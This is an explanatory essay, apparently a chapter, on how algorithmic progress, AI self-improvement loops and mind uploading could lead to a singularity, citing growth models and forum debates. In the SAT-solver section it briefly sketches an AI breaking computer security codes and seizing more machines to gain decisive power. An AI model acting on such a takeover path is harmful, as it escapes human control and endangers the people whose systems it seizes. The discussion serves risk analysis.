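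Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammal brains. The largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain, with 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By 2025 people had fully checked about 2 per cent of those neurons. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of a brain, and people had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Engineers have run simulations close to the size of a human brain on large clusters, but with simplified neurons and no map of any person's wiring, so these simulations test computers more than uploading.

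Checking the maps is the most expensive part. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping the whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for human proofreading, or $100–300 for each of its 70 million neurons. Recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron in total. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons of one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, though AI tools are bringing the cost down.

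Money alone won't supply the missing recordings, because technicians can take as long as they like over a preserved brain but have to record a living one while it works. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammalian brains to remain out of reach for the foreseeable future. Anyone emulating a particular person would therefore have to infer what each neuron does from its shape, connections and chemistry. Some evidence suggests this can work, since the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength in one area of mouse cortex. Nobody has yet shown that it works for a whole brain, even a small one. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away.

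## How better AI algorithms could bring on a singularity

Better algorithms could bring on a singularity in the self-improvement sense without anyone scanning a brain. The argument depends on a loop in which AI systems do research on AI and find better methods, such as a way to train or run a model with less compute. These methods give a project more AI researchers, or more capable ones, without any new chips. The new researchers then look for further methods.

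Shulman's emulated brain engineers, who worked on making emulations cheaper, were in a similar feedback loop, but nobody knew how strong the feedback would be. Economists have begun to measure its strength for AI.

The workforce of AI researchers could be very large from the start. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (words or parts of words) a day. AI systems working on research tasks for up to eight hours produced about 5 × 10⁵ tokens each. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow that the true number could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes AI systems that match human experts and cost no more to run than today's. Current systems don't yet match human experts, and still fail some debugging tasks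 that experienced researchers can complete.

### The software loop and the two chip loops

AI could also improve the hardware it runs on. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), writing for the research organisation Forethought, separate the software loop from one that runs through chip design and another that runs through chip factories. They expect AI to automate the loops in that order.

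| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, data and ways of using a trained model | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹³ times |
| Chip technology | The quality of chips | Many months to bring new technology into factories and make a stock of chips | 75%, together with software | A further 10⁶ times |
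| Chip production | The number of chips, with robots building and running the factories | Years to build a factory | 90%, with all three loops | A further 10⁵ times |

The gains are measured in *effective compute*, which counts doubling efficiency as equal to doubling hardware. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a thousandfold increase has recently produced one jump in ability like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so the software loop has room for about four such jumps. The percentages are their own judgements and don't account for regulation or war.

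The slowest loop, in which robots build chip factories, is the most likely to accelerate. If robots can build every part of a chip factory, including more robots, then twice as many robots can build twice as much, and better robots can build even more. In the software loop, by contrast, researchers can find a given algorithm only once. Only the software loop could cause an intelligence explosion through better algorithms alone. If it proved too weak, an explosion could still happen, but it would have to wait for factories to be built.

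### When the software loop accelerates

The usual model comes from the economics of invention, where Charles Jones introduced it in 1995. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much research labour a given amount of hardware supplies, and let L be the number of researchers. Then

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β),

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ is the return to research effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if they duplicate one another's work, λ is lower. The exponent β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers and a positive β, the percentage growth of A slows down as A rises.

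Full automation changes this, because the number of researchers now depends on the software. On fixed hardware, L is proportional to A. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = k × A^(1+λ−β),

where k is another constant, so the growth rate of A is k × A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because ideas are harder to find. If λ is smaller than β, progress slows down. If they are equal, A grows exponentially at a steady rate. Growth accelerates without limit only if λ exceeds β, and then each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time that the last one took.

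Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 80 per cent as long as the one before, which means that λ exceeds β by about 0.32. The total time for all the doublings is

12 + 9.6 + 7.68 + … = 12/(1 − 0.8) = 60 months.

Infinitely many doublings fit into five years, and in theory A becomes infinite when the five years end. Yudkowsky's half-serious argument about computing speed used the same arithmetic, and the philosopher Toby Ord traces that argument to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985.

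### How long one trip round the loop takes

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the equation treats improvement as continuous, whereas real improvement comes in steps. Researchers find a method, somebody trains a model with it, and only then can the new model start work. Ord calls the length of this cycle the *generation time*.

Suppose that each cycle doubles A and that no cycle can take less than a month. In the example, the first 11 doublings take about 55 months and multiply A by 2,048. The twelfth takes just over a month, and after that A doubles once a month, so its growth is only exponential. By month 60, A has doubled 16 times and is about 65,000 times its starting value, whereas without the one-month minimum the equation makes it infinite. The factories that limited the speed explosion of emulations also reduced growth to exponential.

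Doubling time and generation time are equal in this example only because each cycle doubles A. If each monthly cycle instead squared A, taking it from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, the doubling time would shrink towards zero, but A would still be finite after any number of months. Ord proves that A can become infinite by a fixed date only if infinitely many cycles fit in before that date. The cycles therefore have to shrink towards zero quickly enough that their total length is finite. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on add up to an infinite time, while cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on add up to two years.

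The first nuclear reactor shows how much the time each round takes matters, even when the gain per round stays the same. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes the pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products, so the reaction took two minutes to double. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give a factor of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

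Training is probably the longest step in AI's software loop. Chan and colleagues say the largest runs can take three months or more. Engineers can improve an existing model repeatedly without retraining it from scratch, and more efficient methods could shorten the runs, but nobody knows how far either approach can go. An AI system can rewrite its *scaffold*, the program that surrounds it, in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change. At the other extreme, replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

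Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can be brought arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while generation times shorten, settle into much faster exponential growth once they can't get any shorter, and finally level off. This could still be dangerous. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

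Accelerating growth doesn't show that a singularity in the mathematical sense is coming. If some measure of AI grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the third and so on, it would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date.

### The argument from diminishing returns

Sceptics in the early debate argued that steady gains in ability need repeated doublings of resources. Each doubling of computing power adds roughly the same number of rating points to a chess program. Programs for the board game Go improved in the same way once programmers found search methods that could use the extra power. Like Moss in 1998, the sceptics noted that computers already helped to produce faster computers, and that this loop had produced decades of doublings at a steady rather than accelerating pace.

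A new algorithm usually speeds up only part of a larger task, so the rest limits the gain, just as a fast emulation still has to wait for experiments. Removing a step that takes 5 per cent of the time saves only 5 per cent. If researchers then speed up the next-slowest step, the one after it limits the gain.

The chess example is weaker than it looks because chess ratings are logarithmic. A fixed gain in points multiplies a player's odds of winning by a fixed factor. Ord observes that progress in computer chess is roughly linear in rating points and exponential in odds, and that it is unclear which scale is right.

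The 5 per cent argument also has exceptions, because sometimes the algorithm is the whole task. In 1977, a 129-digit number was published as a factoring challenge, with an estimated solving time of quadrillions of years. Volunteers factored it in 1994, using far faster computers and a far better algorithm. A fast SAT solver, a program that finds values that make any logical formula true, would be a much larger exception, and the sceptics accepted that it would defeat their argument.

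Human evolution was the hardest case for the sceptics. Brains in the human line roughly tripled in size over several million years, and the result was language, science and control of the planet. The sceptics replied that the ape brain was already highly developed and lacked only symbolic thought, so adding it had an enormous effect. They saw no such gap in AI, because engineers work on every promising approach and copy one another's successes, which species can't do. Copying makes it harder for one project to get far ahead, but it doesn't slow the loop of AI improving AI. A gap in AI could also be hard to see in advance, since a chimpanzee brain wouldn't have looked as though anything was missing.

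Yudkowsky used the same history to argue the opposite. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so he saw no sign that each gain in intelligence is exponentially harder to achieve than the last. He admitted that this was a great oversimplification. The evidence also comes from natural selection, so it is a weak guide to how hard the same improvements would be for engineers.

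His 2013 paper turned the dispute into a question about *returns on cognitive reinvestment*, meaning how much more thinking a mind gets when it spends its thinking on improving itself. He described three possible outcomes:

- In an *intelligence fizzle*, returns are only logarithmic. An AI that invests 1,000,000 units of work gains 6 units (using logarithms to base 10). Investing those 6 as well raises the gain to 6.000003, so reinvestment achieves almost nothing.
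- In an *intelligence combustion*, AI gradually takes over the world's mental work and the economy grows faster, but no single system matters much. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
- In an *intelligence explosion*, an AI can reinvest its gains quickly, by rewriting its software or getting hold of more computers, without waiting for new chip factories.

Yudkowsky argued for the third but didn't claim that anyone could calculate the returns. In the growth model, λ equals β for the sceptics' steady doublings and is well below β for a fizzle.

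Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make a modern version of the 5 per cent argument in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They consider an AI system that depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI is good at improving. If each algorithm uses half of the total computation, even an unlimited improvement in one can only double overall efficiency. They expect growth spurts that stall until AI can improve the other algorithm as well. They also think progress could accelerate in tasks that are easy to check, such as optimizing code, without accelerating in most of the work that people pay for.

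### How fast algorithms are improving

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation it takes each year to train a model of a given ability. If the computation needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, a model that takes 900 units to train today would take 300 next year and 100 the year after.

Published estimates vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate of a factor of 3 a year for *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and estimates of 3.5 and 10 for the whole process of making a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about 6, with a range from 1 to 50. Its estimate rises to about 9 when it includes only models with the best algorithms of their time.

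Differences in the rate of progress matter because the gains compound. If the computation needed falls threefold each year, it falls by a factor of 27 after three years. If it falls tenfold each year, it falls by a factor of 1,000 over the same period.

Estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. An estimate for pretraining leaves out everything developers do to a model afterwards, which has become a large part of the work. Outsiders also have to guess how much computation went into most models released since 2024.

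The figure of 6 times a year is also uncertain because it is sensitive to the statistical estimates behind it. In that calculation, capability rises by 0.297 units a year with no extra computation, and by 0.168 units whenever training computation grows by a factor of e (about 2.72). A year of better algorithms therefore has the same effect as multiplying the computation by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. If the second estimate were 0.1 instead of 0.168, the result would be about 19.

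The gain from better algorithms also depends on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested a decade's innovations on small models and found a total gain of about 8 times for models that need around 10¹⁵ operations to train. An earlier estimate for the decade was 22,000 times, or about 2.7 times a year. The paper attributes most of the gap to important innovations that help large models far more than small ones. Measured on a logarithmic scale at 2023 levels of computation, 72 per cent of the gains it found came from switching from an older type of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If so much progress came from one discovery, an annual average is a poor guide to what a larger research workforce would find.

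Another problem with using any of these numbers in the growth model is that they measure savings in training an AI model, while the number of AI researchers a project can employ depends on the cost of running one. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task, partly because hardware has become cheaper.

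### Whether fixed computing power stops the loop

Chan and colleagues use estimates from three areas of AI research, which average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With those values, each doubling of A takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they find that progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. Progress that would take a year at today's pace would then take five weeks.

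The same series reaches infinity after about 19 months, only two months later. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the model breaks down at that extreme, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. Economists have tested such models mostly on growth of a few per cent a year.

The inputs are doubtful too. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, while the usual form of the model caps λ at 1. With λ at 1 and β still at 1.01, the loop would narrowly fail to accelerate, although a new estimate with that cap would probably change β as well. In two of the three areas, the 90 per cent range for the ratio of λ to β extends below 1. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to algorithms may have come from hardware. But most of the estimates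 leave out improvements that developers make after pretraining, so the true ratio could be higher.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to treating research labour as a single quantity. That assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates *efficiency*, how much research AI gets out of each chip on tasks it can already do, from *capability*, the share of research tasks it can do at all.

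Efficiency alone eventually fails because people still have to do the remaining tasks. If AI can do all but a share s of the tasks, unlimited AI labour multiplies research capacity by at most

s^(−1/(1−σ)),

where σ measures how far extra work on some tasks makes up for too little work on others. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the limit is about 6 times if AI can do half the tasks, and about 2,200 times if it can do 95 per cent of them. If extra work on one task could never make up for another, so that σ was 0, the second limit would be only 20 times. Capability alone fails for a different reason. The same chips have to cover more and more tasks, so each task gets less computing power.

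For the loop to sustain itself, each doubling of cumulative research effort has to produce more than one doubling of both capability and efficiency. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 doublings of capability and 1.07 of efficiency, though both ranges extend well below 1. The loop sustained itself in 49 per cent of his simulations, ranging from none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. The overall figure is close to 50 per cent mainly because the estimates of efficiency progress differ so much. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and for training, and a shortage of either could only make a self-sustaining loop less likely.

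Experiments use a great deal of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments, and only 10 per cent for the final training of models it released. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to work out whether more researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. In their baseline model, extra researchers can do so quite easily. In their alternative model, useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, so extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra chips. The data, which include rough measures of wages and computing power, don't settle which model is right.

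Better algorithms don't remove this bottleneck by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for full-scale training in the same proportion. An experiment still has to be just as large relative to the training run it is meant to inform. Researchers might get around this by learning to use small experiments to predict what will work in large models. They can already do this to some extent, but Gundlach and colleagues found that small experiments would have greatly understated the value of the most important discoveries.

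Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case that depends on A, the quality of the algorithms, and T, the computing power used for training. Capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If T stays at 100, capability rises with A until A reaches 100, and then stays at 10,000 however good the algorithms become. But they also offer another explanation for the pattern Gundlach and colleagues found, which is that developers expected to have more chips every year and so looked for methods that would work well on more chips. If the supply stopped growing, developers would have a reason to look for different methods.

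Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how close the present loop is to sustaining itself. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. Improving algorithms by a factor of e adds about 6.5 points. If algorithms improve as fast as research inputs grow, the loop sustains itself only if each point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them four times as productive, over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. That is about 9 per cent a point, so the loop falls short, although Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger.

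That conclusion depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. The 15 per cent threshold assumes that algorithms and research inputs both grow threefold a year. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and inputs still grow threefold, the threshold falls to about 9 per cent, roughly where the loop already is. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, it falls to about 7 per cent, and the loop would already be strong enough. However, Cunningham and colleagues consider the engineers' fourfold figure very likely too high. Research inputs have also probably been growing more than threefold a year since AI systems began to do much of the coding, which would raise the threshold.

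## From a better algorithm to an uploaded mind

Better algorithms might also bring on a singularity indirectly, by making mind uploading possible. That could happen even if AI's software loop turned out too weak to sustain itself. In one version, somebody finds a single mathematical method powerful enough to work out a model of a brain from data. In the other, AI improves gradually and takes over more and more of brain research. Both versions are reconstructed from parts that different people have argued for, because nobody seems to have set out either one in full.

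### What a fast SAT solver could do

A SAT problem is a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false. A solver has to find values that make the whole formula true, or report that there are none. Checking a proposed answer is easy, but finding one can be very hard, because n variables have 2ⁿ combinations of values, or about 10³⁰ for a hundred variables. Existing solvers handle many large formulas well, but nobody knows a method that is fast on every formula.

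Computer scientists usually count a method as fast if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps it takes is at most some fixed power of the problem's length. *P* is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, and *NP* is the class for which it can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time. A computer can quickly translate any NP question into a SAT formula, so a fast solver for every formula would show that P equals NP. Most computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP, though no one has proved it.

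One NP question matters a great deal for AI. Suppose somebody has a set of data and wants to know whether any program at most N bits long can reproduce it within K steps. Checking a candidate is easy, since one only has to run it for K steps and compare the output with the data. To turn the question into a SAT problem:

1. Use N variables for the bits of the unknown program.
2. Use further variables for the contents of the computer's memory after each step.
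3. Add conditions which say that each state of the memory follows from the one before, and that the final output matches the data.
4. Run the solver. If it succeeds, the values of the first N variables are the program.
5. Try other values of N to find the smallest that works. Halving the range each time, 20 runs are enough for programs of up to a million bits.

The limit of K steps is essential because without it, there would be no general way to tell whether a running program would ever finish.

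A LessWrong thread, *What would you do with a solution to 3-SAT?*, gives a simple example of finding the smallest program that produces some data. (3-SAT is a restricted form of SAT that is just as hard in general.) For the numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 and a hundred more from the same series, the smallest program adds the last two numbers to get the next instead of listing them all, so it can also continue the series. One participant thought a 3-SAT solution would make a dangerous AI fairly easy to build. The AI would learn efficiently by using the solver to find a compact model that reproduces what it has observed, and plan efficiently by using it to search for actions that lead to a chosen outcome in that model.

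Another participant objected that the solver can only answer precise questions, and that nobody has a rigorous definition of intelligence. But the proposal doesn't need one, because "find the smallest program that reproduces these data" is already precise. It is less clear how much the smallest program would explain, since stock prices or a genome may not have a simple rule behind them, as a number series does.

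### How much power the solver would give

In 2010 and 2011, LessWrong users argued about whether a fast solver would give one person or one AI decisive power. An AI with a fast solver could break the codes that protect most computers, take over more machines and design better circuits for itself. One user thought this possibility accounted for most of the probability of FOOM, but put the chance that P equals NP at only about 1 per cent.

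An opponent put the chance at around one in a million but thought the consequences would be even more extreme. In the opponent's view, a clever human with a solver that took n² steps could gain a dominant influence over society within weeks, without any AI. The opponent offered to pay $1 million if a provably correct method appeared that took at most n⁴ steps, in return for a one-in-a-million chance of $10,000, worth one cent, if somebody proved that P does not equal NP. The opponent estimated losing about a dollar on average but still found the bet attractive, because a million dollars would hardly matter in a world where such a solver existed.

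The reply was that the owner would have to keep the solver secret. Once people knew about it, they could switch to *one-time pads*, which use a random key as long as the message and which no amount of computation can break. Participants in the 3-SAT thread also disagreed about secrecy. One advised the discoverer to tell almost nobody, and another preferred to publish the method because others would probably find it too. The first then suggested warning banks and security institutions a year or two before publication.

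The survey *P ?= NP* (Aaronson, 2017) gives a reason to expect less than a superintelligence. A fast solver would automate only the kinds of creative work whose results a program can check quickly. Mathematics is the best case, because a program can check a formal proof. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow lists finding a short proof among the hardest problems in NP, along with finding the DNA sequence that best fits a collection of fragments. Kurt Gödel wrote to von Neumann in 1956 that if a machine could find proofs of length n in a number of steps proportional to n or n², it could take over all of a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions except the choice of axioms.

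Music is harder, because somebody would need a program that recognizes a great symphony before the solver could write one. The solver might help train such a program on experts' preferences, but how well the program would then judge music is, in Aaronson's view, an empirical question that mathematics can't answer. Uploading raises the same difficulty, since somebody would need a way to test whether a model of a person is faithful.

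### Applying the solver to a brain

One participant in the 3-SAT thread proposed using the solver to search for short phrases that an uploaded human would judge to be insights, as a way to make progress on problems nobody can state precisely. Because some phrases might persuade the upload without being true, the plan included a limit on their length, a mixture of results from ten uploads and a review by a team. The proposal requires uploading to work already, so it doesn't explain how a better algorithm would lead to an uploaded mind.

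A project could try to create an upload by recording a brain's activity and using a solver to find the smallest program that reproduces the recordings. But researchers don't have complete recordings even for *C. elegans*, let alone for a human, and a solver can't make up for the missing data.

Even with complete recordings, the smallest matching program might not be the person. If engineers could record 86 billion neurons a thousand times a second, within two seconds they would have more readings than the brain has synapses, using a low estimate of 10¹⁴. But many of those readings would be redundant, and a synapse that didn't affect the activity during the recording would leave no trace in it. If the person never thought of a certain childhood holiday during the recording, storing that memory would make the program longer without improving the match, so a search for the smallest program would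 leave it out. Longer recordings would help, and so would a detailed scan of the preserved brain, if the program had to match that as well.

A polynomial-time solver might also be too slow in practice, since polynomial time includes methods that take n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. Aaronson notes that the exponents are usually small for problems people care about and often come down with further research. But at the scale of a brain, even a small exponent matters. The table assumes a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second, enough to run one emulation at the low estimate for a spiking network.

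| Size of the problem | Method that takes n steps | n^1.5 steps | n² steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 10¹⁴, one variable for each synapse | 0.0001 seconds | 17 minutes | 317 years |
| n = 10¹⁸, one variable for each operation in a second of simulation | 1 second | 32 years | 32 billion years |

The larger problem is more realistic because the formula has to describe every step the program takes as well as the program itself. If the brain has 10¹⁵ synapses, as Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap assumes, the figure rises from 317 years to about 32,000.

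Dividing the brain into pieces would save most of this time. With a method that takes n² steps, a million pieces of 10⁸ synapses each would need 10²² steps in total, which the same machine could perform in less than three hours. However, the solver could work on each piece separately only if somebody had recorded the signals that pass in and out of it, and those recordings are missing.

A solver would probably help more by producing a capable AI, which could invent better ways to record and scan brains. Uploading would then depend on how well AI can do research, and AI that can do this research might also be possible without a fast solver.

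### Whether AI needs a fast solver

Some people have argued that hard problems will keep AI weak if P does not equal NP. Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies to this argument and quotes a version of it by the writer Ramez Naam. In Naam's version, the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, and a mind with intelligence 1 can design one with intelligence 2 in some fixed period. A mind with intelligence x does x times as much work in that period as a mind with intelligence 1, so it can design one with intelligence 2√x. Successive minds then have intelligence 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, and never reach 4.

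Gwern objects that this holds computing power fixed. Ten times as much would raise the formula's limit from 4 to 40. The square is also only an assumption, since nobody has measured how hard it is to design a mind.

Most practical work doesn't require solving the hardest possible cases perfectly. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is as hard as SAT in the worst case, yet programs have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible length. Aaronson similarly argues that robots trying to take over the world would only need better rules of thumb than humans have. He adds that rules of thumb don't always work, and that people deliberately design codes to defeat them. Brain research seems more like planning routes than breaking codes, because nobody designed neurons to hide how they work.

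### How ordinary AI could speed up brain research

Tracing neurons through stacks of images is the easiest part to hand over to AI, because software already does most of it and people proofread the results to correct mistakes. If AI did all the proofreading at no cost, the Wellcome Trust's cost estimate for a whole mouse brain would fall by a factor of 24 to 106, to the $200–300 million for imaging.

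The remaining cost is for microscopes and the people who run them. A human brain has nearly 3,000 times the volume of a mouse's, so at the same price per cubic millimetre, imaging it would cost roughly $600–900 billion. Better microscopes could reduce this, and AI might help design them, but people would still have to build them, preserve the brain, cut it and image every slice.

AI could also learn to predict how a neuron behaves from its shape and chemistry. It would have to train on animals for which researchers have both a map and recordings, and an hour of activity takes an hour to record. Many laboratories can record at once, but the delay is worse when one experiment has to finish before anybody can plan the next.

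Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic and once built probes to study small groups of neurons, considers these delays in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He argues that most progress in biology comes from a small number of discoveries, many of them new tools for measuring or changing living things. People could often have made these discoveries years earlier, he says. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing method CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei therefore guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He applies the same estimate to neuroscience. He is very skeptical of a hundredfold speed-up, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments need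 a certain number of rounds.

The Allen Institute forecasts that human emulation is a few decades away. If that means 30 years of ordinary research, a tenfold speed-up would reduce it to three years. If six of the 30 years are waiting time that nobody can shorten, the other 24 shrink to 2.4 and the total is 8.4 years. Amodei is less optimistic. He thinks uploading is almost certainly possible in principle, but will probably take longer than five to ten years even with powerful AI.

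In August 2026 he wrote that it would be possible to cure most human disease in about five to ten years. The LessWrong post *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease*, titled after his words, argues for preserving the brains of people who would otherwise die before the cures arrive. Its author thinks that using AI to upload somebody from a well-preserved brain looks considerably easier than using it to reverse ageing in a living body, and hopes that researchers will soon upload a fly, then a mouse and perhaps a dog. In surveys by the author and colleagues, the median neuroscientist gave a 40 per cent chance that a well-preserved brain keeps its long-term memories, and doctors typically gave a 25 per cent chance that anyone could ever revive such a patient. These figures don't estimate when revival might become possible.

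Other forecasts put mind uploading later. Slashdot's 2025 article *Uploading the Human Mind Could One Day Become a Reality, Predicts Neuroscientist* gives 2045 as the most optimistic date and the end of the century as another possibility. The neuroscientist also considers replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with artificial ones, but points out that nobody can yet replace even one.

In his blog post *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson recommends instead what he does when he can't estimate how long a goal will take, which is to look for an easier question that people will have to answer first. For uploading, a good example is a full emulation of *C. elegans*, which researchers still don't have. If AI soon made that possible, it would be better evidence that improved algorithms could lead to uploading than any forecast about uploading humans. Aaronson also warns that the further away a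 goal is, the more likely people are to discover an unexpected reason why it was the wrong one.

### The probability of the whole chain

The gradual version needs at least five things to happen:

1. AI becomes good enough to do most of the research.
2. Somebody uses it to collect enough data about a human brain.
3. A model built from the data behaves as the person does.
4. Computing becomes cheap enough to run many copies.
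5. The copies bring on a singularity that has not already happened.

If each of the five steps has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. A reader could therefore find every step likely and still have good reason to think the conclusion unlikely.

The 80 per cent figures are illustrative and easy to misuse. If AI were good enough for the first step, the second and third would become more likely, so estimating each step as though the earlier ones might still have failed gives a total that is too low. With 80 per cent for the first step and 90 per cent for each of the others, the total is 52 per cent. Splitting a claim into smaller steps also tends to make it look less likely, unless the estimates go up to match.

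Alternative routes, such as working from a preserved brain or recording a living one, raise the total chance of success. If two routes were independent and each had a 33 per cent chance, the chance of at least one working would be 55 per cent. With three routes it would be 70 per cent. But real routes share steps. If every route needed the same AI and the same cheap computing, and those had an 80 per cent chance each, no number of routes could raise the total above 64 per cent.

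### Uploading as an effect of the singularity

The fifth step is doubtful because an AI that can do most of the research needed for uploading may already have caused a singularity. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, the writer Kevin Kelly gives a secondhand account of some colleagues of Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, who hoped to live forever by moving their minds into computers. They agreed that the technology was far off, but thought that once somebody had designed the first superhuman AI, people could persuade it to develop uploading immediately. They called that moment the singularity, so they expected the singularity to make uploading possible.

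Maes noticed that the predicted dates fell close to the years when the forecasters could expect to die. For a talk in 1993, she compared the predictions she could find with the years when the forecasters would turn seventy, and reportedly they all matched. She kept no data, so Kelly made his own list. In half the cases, the singularity was predicted to arrive before the forecaster turned 100. That is weak evidence of wishful thinking, because a forty-year-old has sixty years until then, and many sincere forecasts would fall within that period. Critics also complained that Kelly's list reduced wide ranges to single dates. For example, it gave 2070 for the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who had also estimated 5 to 500 years.

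Whether uploading would come too late to cause a singularity depends partly on what "singularity" means. An AI better than the best human neuroscientists at every part of their work would nearly meet the threshold sense before it had uploaded anyone. If it did a century of research in a decade, it would probably meet the growth sense. Such an AI could very likely also do AI research, where experiments run on computers and don't require brain tissue. If the software loop is strong enough, a singularity in the self-improvement sense would then probably come before uploading.

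Narrow tools could allow uploading to come first. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, can do in about a minute work that used to take an entire PhD, but it can't run a laboratory or write a better AlphaFold. Similar tools for tracing and modelling neurons might make uploading possible while AI remained below human level at most other work. Uploading could then still bring on a singularity. This is harder to believe now than in 2010, because general AI systems have since advanced much faster than models of whole brains.

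### From brain research to AI

Uploading could also come first and lead to superintelligence. At a workshop after one of the Singularity Summits, nearly everyone hoped that uploads would arrive before human-level AI, except the people trying to build such AI. Somebody in the discussions that followed said that uploads might go crazy as they modified themselves, but that they offered a possible path to superintelligence that didn't end in the destruction of humanity.

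Others doubted that uploads could come first. To emulate a brain, researchers need to know which processes inside a neuron matter and have very powerful computers. Someone with both could test AI designs that used the brain's methods without copying any particular brain. Part of the knowledge needed for an upload might therefore be enough to build an AI.

One participant described how uploads might still come first. Suppose a project emulates the brain of a small mammal, weighing about a gram, at a thousandth of its natural speed. A human brain is about 1,400 times heavier, so emulating one at full speed would take about 1.4 million times as much computing power. The participant expected this success to persuade the military to spend billions on human emulation. If engineers couldn't make the model more efficient, they would need about 20 doublings of computing power, which would take 20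 years at one doubling a year, or 40 at one every two years. That would give AI researchers plenty of time to use what the project had learned. If the first model was very wasteful and easy to simplify, as Hanson expected, human uploads might follow within a few years.

AI has also contributed to brain research. Amodei mentions a mechanism that researchers discovered in artificial networks and others later found in the brains of mice. He expects more such discoveries because artificial networks are much easier to experiment on than living brains.

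If uploads arrived first, their owners could assign them to AI research instead of to making emulations cheaper, as Shulman had in mind. A thousand copies of a leading AI researcher, each running at 100 times human speed, would do 100,000 years of thinking in a year. The AI they designed might then begin a singularity in the self-improvement sense, which uploading would have caused indirectly.

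## Defining the singularity by recursive self-improvement

In the self-improvement sense, a singularity happens when AI designs better AI, which then designs even better AI. This definition describes a mechanism that people can look for. But people read "self", "recursive" and "improvement" strictly or loosely as it suits them, and Anthropic and its chief executive used both strict and loose readings within a week in September 2026.

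### Chalmers's core sense

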